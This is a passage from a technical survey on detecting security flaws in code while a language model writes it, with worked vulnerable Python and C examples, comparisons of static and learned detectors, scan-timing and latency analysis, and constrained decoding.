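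Memory errors depend on sizes that often can't be determined from the function alone. Liu and colleagues discuss a small cURL function called `storebuffer`, which writes one character to a buffer and moves the pointer forward without checking whether there is room. WitGen made it overflow by allocating a single byte and calling the function twice. The developers rejected the report because every caller is supposed to check the space first. The overflow can happen only if a caller skips that check, so analyzing `storebuffer` alone can't settle whether it is a vulnerability, even once the function is finished.

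Missing type definitions have the same effect. In another example by Liu and colleagues, a C function saves `s->a` in a pointer, fills the structure `*s` with zeros and returns the first element behind the pointer. The function always returns zero if `a` is an array inside the structure, but it may return anything if `a` is a pointer to other memory. The definition of the structure shows which case applies, but the function does not contain it.

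A check can also be present but too weak. Han and colleagues describe a task in which the model builds a web address from a prefix chosen by the visitor, followed by a trusted domain. The model's draft rejects empty prefixes and prefixes with a slash. A visitor can still send `evil.com#`, because the `#` ends the host name before the trusted domain. The program then contacts the attacker's server, which is server-side request forgery (CWE-918). Once the model has written the line that sends the request, the code contains all the evidence of the fault, so an analyser doesn't need to wait for the rest of the function. However, its rule must treat a check for slashes as insufficient. A rule that accepts any check as a sanitiser would miss the fault.

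### In the code below

Some operations require the program to do something later, such as free memory after `malloc` or release a lock after `lock.acquire()`. A rule that reports a leak immediately after the allocation would also flag every correct program that allocates memory. The finding is final only when the code still to be written can no longer free the memory or release the lock.

A checker can often detect a missing release before the function is finished. An early `return` leaves the scope on one path, and if the code has not freed the memory by then, no later line can fix that path. Similarly, if a statement between `acquire` and `release` can raise an exception, the function may exit with the lock held. The checker can report this at once unless the code is inside a `try` block that the model has not finished, because a `finally` clause could still release the lock.

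A leak rule must also account for code that passes on the responsibility for releasing a resource. A function that ends with `return buf` leaves its caller to free the memory, and if a function stores the pointer in a global list, the program may free the memory much later. Some languages let the programmer arrange the release before the work starts, as with Python's `with lock:` and Go's `defer f.Close()`, so the checker can rule out a leak of that lock or file straight away.

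A return value must be checked before the program first relies on it. After writing `char *p = malloc(n);`, the model may still test `p` on the next line. If the code writes to the memory at `p` first, a later test is too late.

The same weakness can belong in different rows of the table depending on the programming interface. A cookie without the Secure flag is one example. A Java program typically creates a cookie object, sets the flag with `setSecure(true)`, and then adds the cookie to the response. A finding after the first line is provisional, and it becomes final if the program adds the cookie without setting the flag. In Flask, `set_cookie` takes the flag as an argument, so an analyzer can tell whether it is missing once that single call is complete.

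### Outside the function

An authorisation check could be in several places. In a Flask application, it may be a decorator above the function, a test inside the body, or a hook in another file that runs before every request. Python decorators come before the function header, so a missing decorator is visible from the start, but the check could still be in the body or a hook. If the function returns without a test in its body, only a hook could contain the check, and a checker that reads only the function can't rule that out.

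Cross-site request forgery makes a visitor's browser send a request that the visitor did not intend. Web frameworks usually prevent it for the whole application, with a secret token that every form must contain. The function that handles the form may therefore contain none of the protection code.

Races depend on what else runs at the same time, so a checker usually can't detect them from one function alone. Liu and colleagues describe a report about cURL's cookie code, which removes entries from a list while going through it. If two threads did this to the same list, one could free an entry that the other was still using. The developers replied that the function never runs in two threads at once. A checker can detect some races locally, such as when a program tests whether a file exists and then opens it by name, which gives an attacker time to swap the file before it is opened.

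Errors in business logic, such as a shop accepting the same voucher twice, are even harder to detect. The code is wrong only because it breaks the shop's rules, so the checker needs a written requirement to compare it with. Lunghi and colleagues list business logic and missing authorisation among the faults that pattern rules cannot detect.

Some weaknesses, such as missing permission checks, depend on code outside the function, but that code may already exist. When a coding agent adds a route to an established project, the middleware is already written. If the checker reads it and finds no permission check, it can confirm the vulnerability as soon as the function returns data without checking permissions itself. In a new project, the model may write the middleware last, so the same finding has to stay provisional until then.

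### A Python function, line by line

The function below belongs to a Flask application and returns an invoice. The file already contains the necessary imports, and `db` is an open database connection.

```python
 1  @app.get("/invoice")
 2  def invoice():
 3      num = request.args["num"]
 4      sql = "SELECT body FROM invoices WHERE num = " + num
 5      row = db.execute(sql).fetchone()
 6      body = row[0] if row else ""
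 7      tag = hashlib.md5(body.encode()).hexdigest()
 8      resp = make_response({"body": body})
 9      resp.set_cookie("seen", tag)
10      return resp
```

Four rules scan this code for visitor input in a database query, use of MD5, cookies without the Secure flag, and routes that read invoices without a permission check.

| After line | SQL injection | Weak hash | Cookie flag | Authorisation |
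|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | open |
| 2 | open | open | open | open |
| 3 | open | open | open | open |
| 4 | provisional | open | open | open |
| 5 | **final** | open | open | provisional |
| 6 | final | open | open | provisional |
| 7 | final | **final** | open | provisional |
| 8 | final | final | open | provisional |
| 9 | final | final | **final** | provisional |
| 10 | final | final | final | provisional |

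Line 3 reads untrusted input, which is normal for a web application and doesn't justify a warning. Line 4 puts that input into a query. The model could still write code that rejects non-numeric input before running the query, or that logs the query text without ever running it, so the finding is provisional.

Line 5 runs the query. A second argument, as in `db.execute(sql, (num,))`, would not prevent injection, because `sql` already contains the visitor's text. Only the trailing condition described earlier could still protect the call, and the line break rules that out, so the injection finding is final once the line ends. Line 5 also reads an invoice without checking who asked for it. This authorisation finding starts as provisional, because many programs load a record first and then check whether it belongs to the visitor.

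The MD5 finding becomes final on line 7, but using MD5 is harmless here because the tag only lets the browser detect that an invoice has changed, and nobody gains anything by forging it. The cookie on line 9 contains the same tag, so sending the cookie without the flag also does little damage.

Line 10 returns the invoice, so no later line in the function body can add a permission check. The authorisation finding is still provisional, because a hook registered elsewhere may have turned away visitors who are not logged in. If there is no such hook, any visitor can read every invoice by trying successive invoice numbers, and repairing the query would not fix this. This is awkward for anyone building such a checker, because a potentially serious finding stays provisional while two of the three final findings are harmless.

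### A C function, line by line

The next function reads the first line of a file, copies it to a buffer that the caller supplies, and returns whether the line starts with `#`.

```c
 1  int load(const char *path, char *out) {
 2      char name[64];
 3      char *buf = malloc(256);
 4      FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
 5      if (f == NULL)
 6          return -1;
 7      fgets(buf, 256, f);
 8      strcpy(name, buf);
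 9      strcpy(out, name);
10      free(buf);
11      fclose(f);
12      return buf[0] == '#';
13  }
```

It contains five faults: an unchecked `malloc` (CWE-690), a leak of `buf` (CWE-401), an overflow of `name` (CWE-121, a form of CWE-787), a possible overflow of `out` (CWE-120), and a use of `buf` after the program frees it (CWE-416).

| After line | Unchecked `malloc` | Leak of `buf` | Overflow of `name` | Overflow of `out` | Use after free |
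|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | open | open |
| 2 | open | open | open | open | open |
| 3 | provisional | provisional | open | open | open |
| 4 | provisional | provisional | open | open | open |
| 5 | provisional | provisional | open | open | open |
| 6 | provisional | **final** | open | open | open |
| 7 | **final** | final | open | open | open |
| 8 | final | final | **final** | open | open |
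| 9 | final | final | final | provisional | open |
| 10 | final | final | final | provisional | open |
| 11 | final | final | final | provisional | open |
| 12 | final | final | final | provisional | **final** |
| 13 | final | final | final | provisional | final |

The `malloc` on line 3 can return a null pointer, and it allocates memory that the function has to free. Both findings are provisional, and a warning now would be premature because most models would write the null check or the `free` without help.

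The leak is certain once line 6 is written, when the function is less than half finished. If `malloc` succeeds and `fopen` fails, the function returns without freeing `buf` and never reaches the `free` on line 10. A checker that waited for the closing brace would find the same leak, but only after the model had written seven more lines.

On line 7, `fgets` writes to `buf`, so a null check after that line is too late to prevent the damage. The function also ignores the result of `fgets`, so if the file is empty, line 8 reads leftover data from `buf`.

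Line 8 copies up to 255 characters and a zero byte into a 64-byte buffer. The checker has both sizes and finds no length test before the copy, so its overflow finding is final. Line 9 makes the same kind of copy into `out`, whose size depends on the caller. If all callers supply 64 bytes, every name that fits into `name` also fits into `out`. This second finding therefore remains provisional after the closing brace, and resolving it requires checking the callers.

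Line 10 frees `buf`, which is correct in itself. The use after free arises only on line 12, where the function reads `buf[0]`. The file handle is an example of a cleared obligation, because the function closes `f` on line 11 and `fopen` never opened a file on the early path.

In both functions, most findings become final before the function is finished, but one finding in each remains undecided because it depends on code outside the function. I would not draw conclusions from these proportions, because the two examples are meant to show different kinds of fault.

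### Comparing the classification with published systems

The systems that work during generation broadly fit this classification. Of the 225 Semgrep rules that Lunghi and colleagues used, only 11 interrupted the model. Judging by their names, nearly all of these detect a single suspicious call, such as `eval`, `pickle`, a subprocess with a shell, or a cookie without its security settings. This would be expected if evidence in one statement is the easiest to use early, but it is weak support because the rule set is weighted towards such patterns and many of the other rules had nothing to match in the Python tasks.

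SecReason postpones some of its rules, including those for injection, until the surrounding function or class closes, the code fence closes, or the model stops. In principle, it could detect a straight-line injection sooner, as argued above, because Wang's analysis reports one at the sink. Han and colleagues postpone the scan because checking all the accumulated code after every statement could stall the model.

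Of SecReason's 70 findings on drafts of programs that turned out to be secure, 45 were correct because the draft was vulnerable and the model repaired it later without being warned. A model that reasons before it answers can abandon a draft and write a new one, so a final finding holds only for that draft, not for the program the user receives. The append-only assumption is much safer for code that goes directly into a file.

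Rahman and colleagues raise the strongest doubt about early detection. They argue that most security faults in generated code are omissions, such as a missing validation, which leave no token to flag. In their tests on finished programs, static analysers reported the relevant weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. If most faults are omissions, rules that search for dangerous calls will miss most of them in both finished and unfinished code.

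The argument holds for pattern rules but goes too far as a claim about timing. A missing check has to come before the operation it protects, so a detector can report the omission at that operation. SPLASH uses this by having a language model read a finished program once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer, then comparing how readily each would reproduce every token. Where a check is missing, the difference appears in the code just after the gap. The method ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs and among the top three in 85%. SPLASH needs the finished program, so these results do not show that it would work on a prefix. They suggest, however, that many omissions have a definite position in the code, and that recognising which check is missing is harder than locating the gap.

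## Choosing a detector and deciding when to run it

A checker needs a detector and a trigger, the event that starts a scan, and the choice of each depends on the other. A detector that takes a second per scan would stall the model if it ran after every line, but most detectors that take only a few milliseconds don't follow data through the program.

### Rules for text, trees and data flow

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as `yaml.load(`. Matching it against code requires no parser, so it works on a line that breaks off halfway. Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) built *DeVAIC*, a Python checker with 85 such rules covering 35 CWEs. To write the rules, they collected 240 vulnerable snippets, replaced variable names with placeholders, and looked for the longest sequences that similar snippets shared. For example, two snippets with different faults both read a value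 with `request.args.get` and passed it to another function.

The rule for this pattern imitates taint analysis by searching for `request.args.get`, extracting the name of the variable that receives the result, and searching for a later call with that name in its brackets. Taken literally, this rule would miss the shell injection in the `ping` function, because `host` reaches `os.system` under the name `cmd`. It would also match `is_allowed(host)`, which may be the check that makes the program safe.

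Cotroneo and colleagues tested DeVAIC on 500 short Python snippets from four coding assistants. Three human evaluators judged 271 of them vulnerable.

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | Time for 500 snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | Text patterns | 97% | 92% | about 80 s |
| Bandit | Syntax tree | 84% | 62% | 0.67 s |
| Semgrep | Code patterns | 91% | 58% | 124 s |
| PyT | Taint analysis | 96% | 9% | 253 s |
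| CodeQL | Database and data flow | 85% | 39% | 570 s |

DeVAIC's total is estimated from its mean of 0.16 seconds per snippet (the median is 0.14). Its high recall is weak evidence of how well it handles unfinished code. In this study, "incomplete" means that a snippet lacks an import. This was true of 65 snippets, and the researchers added the missing imports before they ran the other analysers. The test is also probably biased towards DeVAIC, because examples for its rules and prompts for the test both came from the SecurityEval dataset.

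Text patterns are not necessarily fast either. Bandit was about a hundred times faster here than DeVAIC, which matches text patterns, even though Bandit builds a syntax tree. DeVAIC took 0.12 seconds for 73 tokens and 75 seconds for 6,892 tokens, and its time grew roughly with the square of the length. A checker that uses such rules should therefore scan only the new text.

Syntax-tree patterns are usually a better choice than text patterns once the parser can recover from errors. They don't match comments such as `# never call os.system(cmd)`, which a text search would flag, and they can check one statement without the rest of the file. Text patterns are still useful when parsing fails, and as a first filter because they take little compute.

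Meta's CodeShield, which filters code that language models write, combines regular expressions with Semgrep rules and works in two layers. A quick scan examines all the code, and a slower analysis examines only the code that the scan flags. This keeps the average delay short, but the slower analysis can't catch faults in code that the quick scan fails to flag.

Data-flow analysis can trace data from a source to a sink across many lines, but it works poorly on fragments. In *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) ran CodeQL on about 6.7 million JavaScript snippets from programmers who were still typing. CodeQL flagged about 1,284 of them, and over 58% of the findings came from two simple kinds of query that need little context. For SQL injection, code injection and three other classes, it found less than one case per million snippets.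 Lunghi and colleagues point out that CodeQL is also too slow to run after every line. It makes more sense to run it on the whole project after the model has finished.

A faster analyser doesn't help if its rules don't cover the fault. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs and compared the results with each benchmark's security oracle. Together, the two analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. They flagged 80% to 94% on RiskyPy, whose tasks are chosen to trigger these analysers, but they also flagged most of the secure programs there, so a flag barely helped to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones.

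Han and colleagues found a similar gap with Semgrep's official rules, which detected 36.7% of the insecure programs in their study with a precision of 59.8%. When they had a language model write new rules from programs generated for the same tasks, recall rose to 99.7%, although such rules transfer poorly to other tasks. The planned rules are worth testing on a few hundred finished programs before working on speed, to find out what they can detect.

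### Learned detectors

A learned detector is a model that classifies code as vulnerable or harmless. It doesn't need a parser or handwritten rules, so it is attractive for code that breaks off mid-line.

Chan and colleagues at Microsoft took their training data from CodeQL findings in public GitHub repositories. They had about 510,000 vulnerable and 5 million harmless examples in seven languages. Slightly more than half of the vulnerable examples were in JavaScript, and only 137 were in Ruby. To imitate unfinished code, they cut each vulnerable block at a random character before the fault. The detector received the text before the cut as context and classified the text after it.

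This suits a completion tool, which has some code from the programmer and a suggestion to check. It suits a token stream less well because, in the published example, the part after the cut contains the SQL injection and then continues to the end of the function. A checker running during generation would not have the rest of the function yet.

The researchers compared six designs. Zero-shot designs prompt a general model to judge whether a snippet is vulnerable, few-shot designs add solved examples to the prompt, and fine-tuned designs use a model trained further on labelled code. The test set had 906 harmless examples and 100 vulnerable ones from pull requests that fixed a security fault. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

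| Design | Precision | Recall | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 58.9% | 63% | 44 of 906 |
| code-davinci-002, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 48% | 21 of 906 |
| code-davinci-002, zero-shot | 11.1% | 98% | about 786 of 906 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 47.0% | 78% | 88 of 906 |
| code-davinci-002, eight examples | 23.9% | 95% | about 302 of 906 |
| text-davinci-003, six examples | 49.0% | 75% | 78 of 906 |

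CodeBERT is a small model, and the two davinci models are large models from OpenAI. The zero-shot code-davinci-002 found nearly every fault because it flagged nearly everything. In one false alarm, a Codex model reported a buffer overflow in four lines that write through a pointer, on the grounds that the snippet did not show where the program allocated the memory. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as text-davinci-003 gave similarly poor results when asked to "identify potential security vulnerabilities". The table shows its results when asked to "detect any security risks".

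Chan and colleagues chose the fine-tuned CodeBERT, which they call DeepDevVuln, because it was fast and had the best balance of precision and recall. Its F1 was less than two points higher than that of text-davinci-003 given six examples, a small lead for a test with 100 vulnerable examples. After later fine-tuning on other datasets, DeepDevVuln reached an F1 of 96% on one collection of short code slices but only 49% on functions from Chromium and the Debian Linux kernel, where about one function in ten is vulnerable.

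The researchers also claim that DeepDevVuln cuts the vulnerability rate of code-writing models by more than 89%. To test this, they generated 25 completions for each of 40 risky scenarios, removed those that DeepDevVuln flagged, and ran CodeQL on the rest. A scenario counted as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged at least one remaining completion.

| Code-writing model | Vulnerable scenarios without the filter | With the filter | Reduction in the rate |
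|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 71% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 19 | 74% |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 | 7 of 20 | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 | 2 of 24 | 90% |

The headline figure therefore holds for only one of the four models. For three of the models, the filter also left some scenarios without any valid completion, so a programmer would have received no suggestion in those scenarios. CodeQL both labelled the training data and scored the result, so the test measures how well DeepDevVuln imitates CodeQL. The researchers did not test whether the remaining completions worked.

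DeepDevVuln also ran in a VS Code extension with about 100,000 daily users, where it checked the code after every keystroke. On the 6.7 million JavaScript snippets, it could catch up to 90% of what CodeQL found while flagging about 1% of all snippets. CodeQL also flagged fewer than 1,200 of those roughly 67,000 snippets. Some of the others may well have contained real vulnerabilities, since CodeQL misses many in code fragments, but nobody measured how many.

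In February 2023, GitHub announced a similar filter for its Copilot assistant. According to GitHub, the filter uses language models to approximate static analysers, works on incomplete fragments, and blocks suggestions with patterns such as hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection. Chan and colleagues do not say that Copilot uses DeepDevVuln, so their figures are not evidence about Copilot's filter.

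Later studies suggest that general models have become better detectors but still raise many false alarms. On the 500 Python snippets of Cotroneo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 76%, higher than any of the four established analysers, but a precision of only 72%. In *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, Ceka, Qiao and colleagues (2024) used prompts that described the code weaknesses and asked the model to contrast faulty with correct code in its reasoning. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all their prompts did better than static analysers on partial code, and the best improved accuracy by as much as 31.6%. Such a model is more practical to run at the end of a function than after every statement, because it has to reason before each verdict.

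Some reported accuracies don't measure detection. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to explain the correct verdict, which is given in the prompt. The model's output states that verdict in 96.6% of cases.

### Five possible triggers

Suppose a model writes a 600-token program at 100 tokens per second, which takes 6 seconds. The program has 60 lines, 45 statements and 5 functions. If scanning may add at most 5% to that time, all the scans together can take up to 300 milliseconds.

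| Trigger | Scans | Time available per scan | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 600 | 0.5 ms | Forbidden names and grammar checks |
| Every line | 60 | 5 ms | Simple rules in languages with short lines |
| Completed statement | 45 | 6.7 ms | Evidence in a single statement |
| End of a function | 5 | 60 ms | Data flow, missing releases and missing checks |
| End of output | 1 | 300 ms | Helpers that the model writes last, and links between functions |

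Scanning after every token gives the earliest possible warning, but most of these scans are wasted because they fall in the middle of a name or a call. Scanning this often makes sense mainly when the detector controls which token comes next.

Scanning at every line break needs no parser and works well for short Python statements, but a call spread over five lines causes four scans that can't find anything new. Lunghi and colleagues avoid some of this waste by skipping the analyser whenever the code so far doesn't parse. If the checker already uses Tree-sitter, scanning after each completed statement is better because each scan has a whole statement to examine.

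The end of a function is a good time to look for memory leaks and missing checks, and to run detectors that take tens of milliseconds. A weak hash can be detected earlier. A scan at the end of the output covers all the code, including helper functions that the model wrote last. This scan is necessary even if the detector has run throughout, because the model may have changed an earlier draft or left a code fence open.

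More frequent scans also raise the chance of a false alarm. The fine-tuned CodeBERT flagged 44 of 906 harmless examples, or 4.9%. If each scan had this error rate independently, a harmless program would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm over 5 scans and an 89% chance over 45. The real increase would be smaller, because successive scans examine much of the same code and tend to make the same mistakes. A checker can reduce it further by recording which statements it has already checked and reporting each finding only once.

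### SecReason's two tracks

SecReason uses three of these triggers and divides its rules according to how much code they have to examine.

Rules that need only one statement run as soon as that statement is complete. All other rules, including the taint rules, run on a buffer of the code written so far when a function, class or code fence closes or the model stops. The end of a function or class starts a scan only if its code contains the name of a possible sink.

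The sink-name condition saves time, because a function that only formats dates can't contain a shell injection and needs no flow scan. The buffer keeps code from earlier fences, so a rule can connect a source in one fence with a sink in the next. Keeping that code also causes the false alarms on combined drafts mentioned earlier.

In the `ping` function, a rule against every call to `os.system` would fire when the model finishes line 5. A taint rule that requires user input would fire only when the function ends. The delay hardly matters in a five-line function, but in an eighty-line function the model could write a lot of code that depends on the flaw before the warning.

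Splitting the rules into two tracks cuts the number of statements the checker processes in the example program to about a sixth. The program has five functions of nine statements each. If the checker rescanned all the code after each of the 45 statements, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 45 = 1,035 statements. With two tracks, the single-statement rules process 45 statements and the flow rules process 9 + 18 + 27 + 36 + 45 = 135, for a total of 180.

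A rule's track affects both its speed and its accuracy. A rule that needs a source from an earlier line will never fire on the single-statement track, while a rule that needs only one statement will fire later than necessary on the buffer track. To assign a rule, one can copy the line it should flag into an empty file. If the rule still matches, it can run on single statements.

### How early the findings come

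Han and colleagues replayed the recorded output of their six reasoning models through SecReason without interrupting the models. They first measured how many lines of the delivered program had appeared word for word in a code fence during the reasoning. They then recorded how much output remained when a rule first fired on an insecure program.

| Model | Delivered lines already drafted, CWEval | Same, SecCodeBench | Median output left at first finding | Scans per program | Scan time as share of generation time |
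|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.6% | 99.8% | 82% (2,433 tokens) | 107 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 88.5% | 95.2% | 75% (1,599 tokens) | 73 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9% | 73.5% | 69% (4,274 tokens) | 196 | 3.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 78.5% | 85.3% | 62% (682 tokens) | 58 | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 79.5% | 86.8% | 61% (860 tokens) | 68 | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 68.8% | 54% (372 tokens) | 42 | 0.2% |

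Most of the final code therefore existed well before delivery. SecReason flagged 323 of the 324 insecure programs, 299 of them during the reasoning and 24 only while the model was writing the final answer. This detection rate depends on rules written for the same tasks, and ordinary rules would have found far fewer faults. The timing is more likely to carry over, since it depends mainly on when the models draft their code.

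The draft that best matched the final program ended, on average, 45% to 89% of the way through the reasoning. Most first findings came earlier, which suggests that many faults were already present in an earlier draft or near the beginning of the final one. An early warning leaves more time for a repair, but it may concern a draft that the model would have corrected anyway. SecReason made 70 findings on drafts of 564 secure programs, or about one for every eight programs.

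The time left before the model finishes is long enough for fairly slow detectors. Kimi-K3 writes 36 tokens per second, so its median of 372 remaining tokens takes about 10 seconds. MiniMax-M3 takes about 6 seconds to write its median of 682. Half of the cases leave less time, but a detector that takes half a second could still usually deliver its finding in time.

When a model writes its answer directly, its first draft is also the delivered code, so there is no interval between drafting and delivery in which to scan it. The checker must either hold back each statement until the scan finishes or let the user see code that it may later withdraw.

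### Why checking every line took so much longer

Scanning took an average of 0.9% of generation time across the six models, and 3.2% for the slowest case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lunghi and colleagues measured a much greater delay when they ran Semgrep after every line. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, their method that adds each alert to the prompt had these effects:

| Benchmark | Time without a checker | Time with a scan after every line | Increase |
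|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 1.2 s | about 4 s | 3.4 times |
| BaxBench | 3.0 s | about 14 s | 4.8 times |
| RiskyPy | 2.0 s | about 19 s | 9.6 times |

Han and colleagues counted only the time spent scanning recorded output, while Lunghi and colleagues timed the whole process, including interrupted requests, new requests to the provider and code that the model had to write again.

The percentages also depend heavily on the length of the output. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest a typical output of about 6,200 tokens, which takes 50 seconds at 123 tokens per second. The 3.2% spent scanning is then 1.6 seconds, or roughly 8 milliseconds for each of the 196 scans. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, the model wrote a 445-token RiskyPy program in 2 seconds, so an extra 1.6 seconds would have increased that time by 80%.

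Results for the slower Qwen2.5-72B confirm this. It took 20 seconds to write a RiskyPy program without a checker and 1.7 times as long with one, so the checker added about 14 seconds. That is close to the 17 seconds it added to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, but the relative increase was far smaller.

The scans probably also took different amounts of time. SecReason parses incrementally and passes single statements to Semgrep's matching engine. In the test by Cotroneo and colleagues, Semgrep took about a quarter of a second per snippet. At that speed, a RiskyPy program of perhaps 45 lines would need 11 seconds of scanning. By this rough estimate, scanning would explain most of the 17 extra seconds, and restarts and rewritten code could account for the rest.

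### A latency budget

These costs fit into a simple formula. Let N be the number of scans and s the time per scan. Let A be the number of alerts that interrupt the model, r the time to restart generation after an alert, and g the time to write the removed code again. If the model waits for every scan, then

added time = N × s + A × (r + g)

The table applies the first part of the formula to the 600-token program, which takes 6 seconds to generate without a checker. The calculations use 8 milliseconds for a scan by an analyser that stays in memory and 250 milliseconds for an ordinary Semgrep run, both estimates from the studies above.

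| Setup | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser in memory, every statement | 45 × 8 ms = 0.36 s | 6% |
| Analyser in memory, every function | 5 × 8 ms = 0.04 s | under 1% |
| Ordinary Semgrep run, every line | 60 × 250 ms = 15 s | 250% |
| Ordinary Semgrep run, every function | 5 × 250 ms = 1.25 s | 21% |
| Ordinary Semgrep run, end of output | 1 × 250 ms = 0.25 s | 4% |

Scanning every line with an ordinary Semgrep run would make writing the program take 21 seconds, 3.5 times as long as without scanning. Keeping the analyser in memory would help most, followed by scanning less often.

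Alerts can add more delay than scans. If a restart takes 0.5 seconds and the model has to rewrite 30 tokens, each alert adds 0.8 seconds. Two alerts add 1.6 seconds, over four times the total for all 45 fast scans. A false alarm adds as much delay as a correct one, so once scans take only a few milliseconds, removing unreliable rules is better than making the analyser faster.

A checker can also scan in the background while the model keeps writing. The model then doesn't have to wait, but if the finding is correct, it may have to delete what it wrote during the scan. In the example, the model writes 25 tokens, or two and a half lines, during a 250-millisecond scan. Scanning after every line would therefore soon create a queue, since a new line arrives every 100 milliseconds. The checker should skip outdated versions and scan the newest one, which contains all the earlier lines.

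Background scans must still finish before the code takes effect, so when a coding agent is about to run a command or save a file, the checker should hold that action until it has scanned the complete code. A quarter-second delay is acceptable here because it happens only once per action.

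## Blocking or requiring tokens as the code is written

A scan can only find faults that the model has already written. In constrained decoding, a checker reads and changes the model's token probabilities to remove tokens that would break a rule before the decoder picks one. This works with open-weight models that a team runs itself, but often not with hosted models, because many providers return only the chosen text.

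### One step of constrained decoding

For every new token, the decoder goes through four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The checker sets the probability to zero for every token after which no acceptable completion exists.
3. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The decoder picks a token from what is left.

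Let q be the request, p the prefix and t a candidate token. Let C(p + t) be 1 if at least one completion of p + t satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise. The new probability of t is

P′(t | q, p) = P(t | q, p) × C(p + t) / Σᵤ P(u | q, p) × C(p + u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. The method in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) draws a token and tests only that one. If the token fails, the method sets its probability to zero and draws again, which gives the same distribution as testing every token. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) reports that a similar procedure was more than three times as fast as two methods that work out the permitted tokens in advance. Recent models mostly write valid code,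 so the first draw usually passes.

Suppose a rule bans any mention of `os.system` and `os.popen`, and the model has just written `os.` in the `ping` function. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `system` | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| `popen` | 0.06 | no | 0 |
| `path` | 0.03 | yes | 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 |
| `getenv` | 0.01 | yes | 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 |

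The decoder will now write `os.path` or `os.getenv`, which satisfy the rule but can't run a ping. The usual fix starts with `subprocess`, but the model had already written `os` one token earlier. The rule allowed `os` because it could still lead to harmless completions such as `os.path`.

Li and colleagues mention that masking can distort the model's distribution. To measure the distortion in the example, suppose the model chooses `os` with probability 0.9 and `subprocess` with probability 0.1, and that everything after `subprocess` is acceptable. Without a checker, 86.4% of programs break the rule, 3.6% use a permitted part of `os`, and 10% use `subprocess`. If one generated whole programs and discarded those that break the rule, 74% of the rest would use `subprocess`. With masking, only 10% do, because masking shifts all the probability of the banned `os` programs to the permitted ones.

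Generating whole programs and discarding the unacceptable ones keeps the model's own preferences among the rest, but here it would take about seven attempts per usable program. Another remedy is to keep unfinished alternatives, as the general algorithm in *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does by storing them in a list. The decoder can then abandon `os.` and return to `subprocess`, which a decoder that only moves forward can't do.

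Tokens also don't line up with the units of a programming language. Li and colleagues give the example of `({`, which is one token for the model but two symbols for a parser. A tokeniser may also split a banned name in several ways, so blocking a single token ID isn't enough. The checker has to compare characters and test the whole of each candidate token.

### What the checker has to decide

A prefix is completable if at least one completion satisfies the constraint. Mündler and colleagues point out that an ordinary compiler can't test this because it rejects unfinished code.

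If the constraint is that a rule must not match, a prefix stops being completable exactly when the rule's finding becomes final. A mask based on completability therefore has to permit any token that leads only to a provisional finding. In the `ping` function, the mask cannot refuse anything before the line that runs the command, and by then the model has already built an unsafe command. An exact checker for Python would even allow `os.system(cmd)` and refuse only the line break after it, because a condition could still follow the call.

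Nagy and colleagues distinguish sound checkers from complete ones. A sound checker accepts only prefixes that can be completed into a program satisfying the constraint, so the decoder never enters a dead end. A complete checker accepts all such prefixes, so it never excludes a valid program. If the decoder also tests the finished program against the constraint, every program it returns will satisfy the constraint, even with an unsound checker. However, an unsound checker can lead the decoder into dead ends, which wastes generation and sometimes leaves it with no program to return.

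No algorithm can decide completability for security properties in general. One reason is that, even for finished programs, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what the program does when it runs, such as whether a visitor's text can ever reach a shell.

Nagy and colleagues note that completability remains undecidable in general even for a simpler rule that an analyser can check on any finished program. For example, suppose a rule accepts a file only if it ends with a number n such that a given program stops within n steps. Anyone can check a finished file by running that program for n steps. But to decide whether an empty prefix can be completed, the checker would have to determine whether the program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is undecidable.

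Existing methods avoid this problem by checking something narrower than security. These checks range from a list of forbidden labels to logical conditions on the values of variables.

### Forbidding the model's own warning labels

Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023), in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*, trained a model to label vulnerable lines, then blocked it from generating the label during decoding. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. They are hard to change after deployment, so preventing faults matters more than usual.

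The researchers started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it on 186,397 Ethereum contracts. They then trained it for another hour on contracts in which a label preceded each known vulnerable line. Each of ten vulnerability types, such as integer overflow, had its own label. The tokeniser would have split the overflow label into four pieces that also occur in ordinary code, so the researchers added every label to the vocabulary as a single token.

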